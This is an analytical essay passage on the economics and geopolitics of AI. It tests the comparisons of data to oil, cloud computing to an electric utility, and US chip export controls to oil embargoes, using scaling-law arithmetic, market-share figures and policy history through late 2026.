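Lee has since changed his explanation for China's progress. In March 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, he said China was perhaps three months behind the United States in some core technologies and ahead in some areas, such as infrastructure software engineering (Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025)). Later that year, VentureBeat reported that he described several parallel contests with different winners and stressed that American investors favoured language models while Chinese investors favoured robots and hardware.

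By September 2026 Kai-Fu Lee was crediting efficient engineers and open-weight models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026). He said DeepSeek might have only 1 to 3 percent of its American competitors' computing power and still get nearly comparable results. He expected China to win on reach by offering poorer countries AI close to the best at a much lower price, as Google's Android did against the iPhone. In November he still named profits and open-source models as what Americans misunderstand about Chinese AI companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, 2026). If China does overtake the United States by 2028, it will be hard to attribute much of that to data from bicycle rides and mobile payments.

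### What critics said at the time

The most useful criticism came in July 2019 from Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago. His *Much Ado About Data* compares data with labour, because a country's economy depends on the skills and mobility of its workers as well as their number. Sheehan split the value of data into five elements and asked which country was ahead on each.

- **Quantity** was about even. WeChat had the larger home market, but its 1.1 billion users were fewer than Facebook's 2.3 billion worldwide.
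- **Depth**, or how much of each user's life the data records, favoured China because people there did so much by phone.
- **Quality** favoured the United States, where records were more accurate and more often in a consistent digital form. An algorithm cannot learn much from thousands of handwritten diagnoses.
- **Diversity** also favoured the United States. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces might do badly in Ethiopia or Norway.
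- **Access** favoured China, where city governments gave companies data from cameras in public places.

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective and did not weight the five elements, so his comparison has no overall winner. It does show that Lee's tenfold figure covered only quantity and depth, and that even the quantity part left out American companies' foreign users.

Sheehan also noted that some new systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, generated their own training data by playing against themselves. If such methods spread, he wrote, data might lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent. Chips did become much more valuable, but at first because developers trained larger models on far more text. The trial-and-error training Sheehan had in mind became important to leading language models only later.

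Sacks, who would call the gap narrow in 2026, told the South China Morning Post in 2019 (*Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*) that the data advantage was a myth that helped opponents of American privacy law. A CSET paper found that commercial data would be of little use for military AI, because a weapon needs data from the environment where it will operate.

In 2020 two scholars argued that abundant data might harm China through something like the resource curse, in which oil-rich countries sometimes neglect other industries. Their example was the electric car, which looked more promising than the petrol car in the early twentieth century until huge oil discoveries, among other things, favoured petrol. Plentiful data could likewise commit China to AI that needs a lot of data, when a system that learned from few examples, as people do, would be more valuable. The scholars expected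 the data-intensive approach to run into diminishing returns, and perhaps even another "AI winter" in which funding dried up.

They were right to doubt that China would soon take the lead, but their reason has held up poorly. The next breakthrough was the large language model, which needs more data than almost anything before it. The idea of a curse may be partly right, since many of China's leading AI companies in 2018 specialised in face recognition, where local data was plentiful, and that gave them no head start in language. But American companies were also building systems that needed a lot of data, and did not suffer for it.

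### Why the mechanism failed for language models

Lee's first premise was already false when he made the forecast. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Few people realised how important it would become, so it would be unfair to blame Lee for missing it. His caveat was accurate, since another breakthrough did come and the United States led in using it.

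The premises about data also failed. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so developers want large amounts of writing and computer code. Much of this is public and easy to copy. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, gives away an archive of billions of web pages, and both American and Chinese developers have trained on it. China therefore could not withhold the main raw material from its competitors, who could not easily keep it from China either.

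Data also varies in what it is useful for. A record of a billion takeaway orders can help a delivery company predict demand, but it is of little use for training a model to handle law or programming. More than 40 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, and only around 5 percent are in Chinese. Most of the data China had in abundance was therefore unsuited to training such a model, and China had no advantage in the data that was suitable.

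A forecast about trade in data had already failed because of the same property. In 2011 the World Economic Forum predicted that data would become "a new asset class". Nine years later, The Economist's *Are data more like oil or sunlight?* found that most data never changed hands. Each company collects data differently and for its own purposes, so a dataset that is worthless to one company may be very valuable to another, and buyers and sellers struggle to agree on a price.

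Lee's argument also needed more data to keep bringing large gains. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they built with it:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable.

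Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which cuts it by about 18 percent. The next doubling cuts the remainder by another 18 percent but takes twice as much new text. Halving the term takes about twelve times as much data, which is more than the advantage Lee claimed for China.

The effect on the total loss is smaller still. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its data term is about 0.16 and its total loss about 1.94. With ten times as much text, the same model would have a loss of about 1.86, an improvement of 4 percent. Small changes in loss can noticeably affect what a model can do, so the extra text is worth having, but the advantage it gives is far from insurmountable.

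Training computation also grows roughly in proportion to model size times the amount of data (*N* × *D*), so training the same model on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much computation. Even if China had held a tenfold surplus of useful text, its shortage of chips would have made that text hard to exploit.

The original numbers were slightly wrong. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the DeepMind paper's charts and got a different fit. The DeepMind team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. In the corrected formula the exponent on *D* is about 0.37, so doubling the data cuts the data term by about 22 percent. This adds little support to Lee's argument, because for a model like Chinchilla the data term is only about half as large as in the original formula, and ten times as much text would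 improve the total loss by only about 2 percent. Both versions wrongly treat all text as equally good, so neither can be used to estimate the value of a small amount of excellent data.

### The market in training data

The best defence of the oil comparison is that AI developers now pay large sums for data. The discussion site Reddit began charging for bulk access to its posts in 2023, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay it about $60 million a year. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to license articles from the publisher News Corp, in a deal that The Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years.

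Websites have also been closing themselves to developers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, studied the instructions that sites give to web crawlers. By 2024, sites had placed full restrictions on about 5 percent of the text in one widely used collection, and on over 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions were less than a year old. They are requests that developers can ignore at some legal risk, but data that anyone could take in 2018 is becoming easier to withhold.

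Copyright law has raised the price of data too. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment settled a dispute over pirated copies, so it isn't evidence that the data was scarce. The judge had ruled in June that training on books the company had bought and scanned was fair use. A competitor could still buy one copy of each book to train on for far less than $3,000.

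The scarcest data is the kind that developers commission. In 2020 the start-up Scale AI had 30,000 people labelling footage from self-driving cars, in an industry that mostly employed workers in low-wage countries. By 2025 developers also wanted doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and grade models' answers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI that June, and in October Mercor, which recruits such experts, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. A developer can keep this data secret, and a small amount may be worth more than a lot of ordinary web text.

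Humby's version of the comparison has held up fairly well, since raw data is worth much more after skilled people have worked on it. Some data is also scarce and excludable, as The Economist's 2017 argument required. But the sellers do not have an oil producer's power. Reddit licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI, which would be impossible with a barrel of oil. Expert data is closer to a manufactured good than to a mineral, because anyone with enough money can hire experts to make more. And in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers paying for fast, reliable delivery of Wikipedia's text, which anyone may copy for free.

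None of this supports the claim that China is the Saudi Arabia of data. Many of the best-known sellers of text are American, and so are Scale AI and Mercor. China has gone further than most countries in treating data as a commodity. Beijing has formally designated data a "factor of production", like land and labour, as the Trivium China Podcast discusses. China was also the first country to create official markets for data, and it lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*. These measures may help Chinese companies find and buy useful records from one another, but they do not give Beijing anything that American developers need and cannot get elsewhere.

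## Cloud computing as an electric utility

The idea that people would buy computing from large central plants is older than any comparison of chips or data with oil. In 1961 John McCarthy, a computer scientist at MIT, said that computing might someday be "organized as a public utility just as the telephone system is". Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and some would sell services to others (*The Cloud Imperative*, MIT Technology Review, 2011). McCarthy gave no date, and he compared computing to the telephone network, not the power grid.

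McCarthy's MIT colleague Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, made the comparison with electricity explicit. Computing and electricity were both useful for almost anything, and neither could be stored, so a supplier had to build enough capacity for the busiest hour. Greenberger expected one or two giant firms to dominate if private companies ran the industry, and thought that big users of computers might be among them, as Amazon later was. But Greenberger thought it uncertain how computing utilities would develop, because electricity is much the same whoever generates it, while the course of a computation depends on a continuing exchange with the user.

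In 2006 Greg Papadopoulos, chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote that the world needed only five computers. By a "computer" he meant a worldwide network of data centres controlled by one organisation (Dawn, *Scientists probe theory of a world with only 5 computers*). He predicted that the industry would look like the energy business, with "a half-dozen global giants, a few dozen national and/or regional concerns", and then specialists (quoted in Dempsey, 2007, *Only five computers?*).

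The business writer Nicholas Carr gave the fullest version of the analogy in *The Big Switch* (2008). Carr argued that most company computers stood idle most of the time, whereas a central plant could keep its machines busy by serving customers in different time zones. He compared company computers to the generators that factories once ran for themselves. American factories produced about 60 percent of the country's electricity in 1907, but by 1930 utilities produced 80 percent, because their large turbines and varied customers made their power cheaper.

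These forecasts combined several claims, some of which have proved more accurate than others. Nobody stated the claims about interchangeable service and prices as firmly as the rest, but both follow from the assumption that computing would develop like electricity.

| Claim | Main source | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will stop running their own machines | Carr | Partly happened | Sound for ordinary business computing, weaker for AI |
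| A few suppliers will remain | Greenberger, Papadopoulos | Happened | Partly right: scale mattered, but so did the difficulty of leaving |
| The service will become interchangeable | Implied by the comparison | Did not happen | Failed because providers did not adopt common standards |
| Prices will fall to cost | Implied by the comparison | Did not happen | Failed because customers could not easily switch |
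| The state will regulate computing as a utility | McCarthy and Greenberger, as a possibility | Did not happen, apart from some narrower rules | Failed because rival firms built competing plants |

### How far companies gave up their own machines

Carr first made the argument in a 2005 article. A reply, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Finishing Off IT*, said that it might not be coming true, because companies were taking some functions back from outside contractors. That judgement was premature. By 2025 the cloud ran 36 percent of computing workloads, the same share as companies' own premises, according to an analyst at the research firm Omdia in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Carr's prediction was more accurate than a forecast that companies would keep most of their computing in-house, but companies had not abandoned private data centres as they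 had private generators.

Carr's mechanism was the pooling of demand, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose each customer needs one server on average, with a standard deviation of one, and wants enough capacity for a surge of three standard deviations. A customer alone must own four servers. If *n* customers share a plant and their demand varies independently, then

capacity per customer = 1 + 3/√*n*

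With 100 customers, that is 1.3 servers each. The saving shrinks if everyone is busy at the same time, and a customer whose demand never varies saves nothing.

Training a large AI model is close to that last case. A developer may keep thousands of chips running day and night for weeks, which leaves few idle hours to share. This helps explain why Meta, whose data centres mainly serve its own products, expects capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*). Steady demand can also make ownership cheaper for ordinary computing. Dropbox, which stores files for hundreds of millions of people, moved most of those files from Amazon's machines to its own and reported saving about $75 million over two years.

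### The few large suppliers

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives the shares estimated by the research firm Synergy:

| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
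| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

Papadopoulos was about right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the six candidates he mentioned, although he declined to bet on any of them. The others were Yahoo and eBay, which did not become large cloud providers, and Salesforce, which has 2 percent. He was less accurate in betting that one of the five, perhaps the largest, would be a "Great Computer of China".

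He also expected the giants to buy their equipment from a few specialist suppliers, as power companies buy turbines from General Electric, and hoped Sun would be one. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and the largest cloud companies went on to design many of their own servers and some of their own chips. But they depend heavily on Nvidia, so Papadopoulos was right to expect powerful suppliers, although Sun did not become one.

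Building on this scale is now very expensive. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Google expects $195–205 billion, Fitzgerald reports. Some of this money goes to things other than cloud computing, such as Amazon's warehouses and the data centres Google needs for search.

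Cloud companies also spend much of their capital on equipment that wears out sooner than a power station. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. Newcomers therefore have a chance to enter the market with each generation of chips, as Samsung did in memory.

Several newcomers to the cloud market rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, which started out mining cryptocurrency, went from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years (TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*). By the third quarter of 2026 it had 2 percent of the market. SpaceX, which had acquired the AI developer xAI, had 3 percent, and Anthropic had 2 percent. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some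 to merge.

The newcomers have slowed the market's concentration but reversed it only slightly. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61 percent in late 2023 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and is now back to about 61 percent. Some newcomers also depend on the leaders for business. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and in October 2026 Microsoft attributed its lower-than-expected spending partly to late deliveries of outside capacity. This closely parallels the electricity industry, where utilities often buy power from independent generators.

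### Why the service did not become interchangeable

A factory could change its electricity supplier without replacing its motors, provided that the voltage and frequency stayed the same, but a cloud customer that changes supplier often has to rewrite its software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out fairly similar virtual machines, but they also sell databases, security tools and AI services that use each company's own commands and settings. These services save customers work at first, but each one they adopt makes leaving harder. Greenberger foresaw part of this problem in 1964, warning that a computing utility's core software might be useless on any other machinery.

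Moving data adds another cost. Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in free but charge an "egress fee" to send it out. At Amazon's standard American prices in 2025, storing a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, cost about $21,500 a month, and sending it out over the internet cost about $54,000. A company could afford to pay that once to leave. The fee does more to deter companies from using two clouds together, because they pay again each time data passes between them. It is therefore usually cheaper to buy new services, including AI, from the cloud that already holds the data.

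AI chips have made cloud services even less alike. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, and software tuned for one needs more work to run well on the other or on Nvidia's chips. For years developers who wanted TPUs had to rent them from Google, but Fitzgerald reports that Google is now building up stock to sell complete TPU systems. The cloud companies also keep much of their capacity for their own models and products. An electric utility rarely competes with the factories it supplies, but Google rents computing power to AI developers whose models compete with Gemini.

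Customers had good reasons to choose a large cloud supplier, such as its range of services and number of locations, and then good reasons to stay. The market could therefore become concentrated without a uniform product. Compute futures use a standard chip-hour, but a customer switching suppliers would still have to move its databases and rewrite its programs.

### What the regulators found and changed

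The British communications regulator Ofcom studied the cloud market for a year and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023, partly because of egress fees (Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*). The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that competition "is not working well". Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA had also found specific obstacles, which its *Actions on cloud and business software* lists as egress fees, barriers to making different clouds work together, and Microsoft's terms for running its business software on rival clouds. On its own, the low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied.

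The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets a cloud customer leave with at most two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge a departing customer no more than its own costs for the move, and after that it may charge nothing. Providers may still pass on the cost of data transfers to a customer that uses several clouds at once.

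The Data Act had some effect before it applied. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped egress fees for departing customers in early 2024. Google gave these customers 60 days to move, which it thought was long enough to cover the Act's various timelines, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

The British inquiry imposed no binding remedies. It recommended a further investigation under new digital-markets powers, but the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and on making services work together (Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*). In October 2026 the CMA said that both companies had cut switching fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026)). It also proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business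 software, which would let it impose rules on the company (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)).

These measures make leaving cheaper but do little to reduce the amount of software that a departing customer must rewrite. They also haven't brought prices down to cost. A given amount of computing has become much cheaper since 2006, mainly because chips improved, but the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns above their cost of capital. Strong demand also protects those returns. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over the past year, but Amazon is paying now for equipment that will earn money for years, so the figure doesn't mean that it sells computing at a loss.

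Governments have not turned the cloud into a regulated utility, with approved prices and a duty to serve everyone. They regulated electricity that way largely because a second set of wires down the same street would be wasteful. Greenberger saw that computing firms could use existing telephone lines, which weakened the case for regulation, but thought the cost of software might restore it. It hasn't so far, since at least three companies have built competing systems. Regulators have mostly tried to make switching providers easier instead. The closest equivalent to utility supervision is in finance. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector and began to oversee their reliability directly.

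### Where the data centres are and who owns them

Maria Lindh, who studied the history of the utility metaphor, argues that it makes new information technology seem neutral and politically unobtrusive, which plays down what is at stake. The location and ownership of data centres support this criticism. Most countries generate the bulk of their own electricity, and a government can take over a domestic power station in an emergency. Cloud customers may instead depend on machines abroad, or on local machines that a foreign company controls remotely.

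Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford counted the AI data centres that cloud companies offer to outside customers. The New York Times published their results in June 2025. Only 32 countries had any. American companies ran 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so firms from two countries ran about 95 percent. Small and huge sites count equally, and the data leave out private clusters and predate the largest projects in the Gulf, so the count is a poor measure of computing power but better evidence of how many countries would have to rely on a foreign supplier.

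Relying on a foreign cloud provider can expose customers to the decisions of other governments. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the company, although India had not. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. European governments have a similar worry about the United States, where a 2018 law can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

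Governments have responded with policies for "sovereign cloud", meaning services that a foreign state cannot easily inspect or shut off. France's security standard, SecNumCloud, limits each non-European shareholder to 24 percent of a provider and all of them together to 39 percent. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million and planned to score bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, including their legal exposure and supply chains.

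American companies have adapted to these policies. The French defence firm Thales controls a company that runs Google's technology and meets the SecNumCloud standard. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany. It has local management but an American parent company. Synergy estimates that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022 and remained at that level in mid-2025.

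Papadopoulos came closer than Carr on this point, since he expected regional suppliers to exist mostly "to meet national needs". But he did not say how independent they would be. The Oxford researchers distinguish three questions: where a data centre is, which country its operator comes from, and who supplies its AI chips. A French company running a data centre in France still usually buys its AI chips from Nvidia.

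## Chip export controls as an oil embargo

Foreign data centres depend on AI chips that Washington can cut off, and in October 2022 it began cutting off China's supply. Commentators often call the policy an embargo, and the best-known embargoes involved oil: the American one against Japan in 1941, and the Arab one against the United States and several other countries in 1973.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, released the rules on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing power of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then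 the standard chip for training AI, reached both, and officials would normally refuse a licence for it.

The same rules restricted the tools for making advanced chips in China, and barred American citizens and residents from helping the most advanced Chinese plants without a licence. Oil embargoes have usually not limited the buyer's ability to produce its own oil. In 1973 Arab producers could refuse to sell oil but could not stop Britain from drilling in the North Sea.

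### What people expected

Some observers thought the controls would cripple China's industry almost at once. In October 2022 a Chinese-language commentator who posts as lidangzzz wrote that American staff and suppliers had abandoned China's advanced chip plants overnight, and that the industry had no chance of survival. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated the thread, which spread widely. That month Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS described Washington's aim as "strangling with an intent to kill", but he did not predict that it would succeed.

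Chip executives mostly expected the controls to backfire. Peter Wennink, who then ran the lithography company ASML, said in January 2023 that if China could not buy advanced chipmaking machines, it would eventually succeed in developing its own. In May 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China would build chips itself if it could not buy them from the United States. Both men had sales to protect, but their predictions could still be right.

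The forecast of war predates the export controls. In June 2020, after the US government moved to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison asked in The National Interest whether the campaign against Huawei could trigger a real war. He cited the oil embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor as a precedent.

Of these forecasters, only Allison reasoned explicitly from oil, and he gave no date or probability. The others are worth scoring because they expected, as a reader of oil history might, that an economy without a vital input either stops or finds a substitute.

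### What the embargoes of 1941 and 1973 did

In 1941 Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. Officials then refused to release the money to pay for oil, although his order did not formally ban oil sales, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan had reserves for about two years, less in a major war, so its naval planners could estimate when their ships would have to stop. The oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, were within reach. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December and captured the oil fields early in 1942.

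The embargo was only one cause of the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its leaders refused to withdraw, though doing so might have restored their oil supply. The embargo left them limited time to find another supply before their reserves ran out, and the East Indies had oil they could seize.

The 1973 oil embargo worked differently. During the October war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers refused to ship oil to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries, and also cut their total output. The refusal did little harm, because oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and supplied the embargoed countries from elsewhere. The damage came from the output cut, which lowered world production by roughly 7 percent. The posted price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to almost $12 by January 1974.

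The Arab states lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without having ended American support for Israel. Over the next decade, importers used oil more sparingly, built up reserves and opened new fields in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC's share of world production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985.

Neither precedent supports a forecast of sudden collapse. Japan fought for almost four more years, and the countries that the Arab producers singled out in 1973 suffered little more than their neighbours. The precedents also support different predictions about how a target will respond, since Japan went to war and the oil importers of the 1970s found substitutes. The chip controls also lacked the cut in world output that made 1973 so painful. Nvidia sold to other customers what it could not sell to China, so there was no worldwide price shock.

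### Four years of tightening and loosening

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | It drops the connection-speed test and extends the chip controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | It requires foundries to check who is really ordering advanced chips |
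| April 2025 | It requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, in effect banning the chip |
| July 2025 | It reverses the H20 decision |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the faster H200, with a 25 percent charge |
| January 2026 | New rules put H200 sales under case-by-case review |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States issues a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |
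| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped selling H200s to China |

As with the 1990s limits on computer speed, sellers designed products to fit each new rule. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. After the 2023 rule restricted those chips too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less processing power but very fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

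US policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China changed quickly in 2025. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the April decision to restrict sales, won permission to sell again three months later, and in August agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

The H200 was a much larger concession, with more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face longer waits for chips. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American users, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Nvidia routed the chips through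 the United States so that the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). For this class of chip, the policy had become more like an export tax with a quota than an embargo.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August, Beijing began admitting limited numbers under its own import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

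Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. EconoTimes, which also published *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), reported in a headline that the US had approved more than 879,000 AI chips. Even if models and prices varied, Chinese buyers seem to have received only a small part of what Washington had approved.

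### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. The best public estimate is from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which said in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the H20 ban. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth.

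Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not say how many, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings should have established. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

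Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries, which was easier than smuggling and, for years, mostly legal. An oil importer has no such option, because the oil has to be physically delivered. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

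Megaspeed's history shows that a buyer's nationality on paper can reveal little. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department, recounts it from New York Times reporting. In October 2023 Washington barred chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres, but it won a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions and bought chips without needing a licence.

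Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies reportedly kept supplying it. American investigators are examining whether some of its chips went on to China. Megaspeed has said its business was lawful.

The rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to end this trade. The limit on what a data centre may provide to Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used for individual chips since 2023, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

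12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Developers train frontier models on many times that number. Data centres linked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products people see, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

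### After the November rule

The government was divided over the new rule. The Commerce Department normally drafts chip controls, but its own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. McGuire told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

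Nvidia's Huang had resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct, and five days later his temporary replacement, Colette Kress, announced the halt to H200 sales. Technopolis News reported that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, though Kress said other customers' orders would make up for the loss.

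The United States put Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on its trade blacklist on 23 November, the same day Nvidia reinstated Huang as CEO (China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026)). Alibaba called the allegations that its subsidiary had diverted chips "erroneous". Huang's return might have been expected to bring a softer policy, because he had argued for years that Nvidia should be able to sell to China. Ten days after his reinstatement, he told the Senate that Washington sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

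Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The meeting was friendly, but disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Trump seemed to treat limits on the most sophisticated chips as a separate matter from continued sales of lesser ones, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Beijing mostly showed restraint.

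Washington has held back too. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to many of the listed companies' subsidiaries, but less than two months later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Both governments have used controls to bargain, so their policy is hard to predict from the properties of chips alone.

### Falling behind instead of running out

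A chip embargo acts more slowly than an oil embargo because chips are a stock. Suppose two sides each start with 100 units of compute. One can buy freely and doubles its total every year. The other gets no new chips and loses a fifth of what it has each year, as chips fail or become too costly to run. After *t* years, the share held by the side that has been cut off is

0.8^*t* / (2^*t* + 0.8^*t*) = 1 / (1 + 2.5^*t*)

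No real embargo is this complete, so the table also includes a case in which the embargoed side still gains 40 units a year from smuggling and its own factories. The last column shows an oil importer that starts with two years' reserves and keeps burning oil at the usual rate.

| Year | Side that buys freely | Side cut off completely | Its share | Side that still gains 40 a year | Its share | Oil reserve left |
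|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
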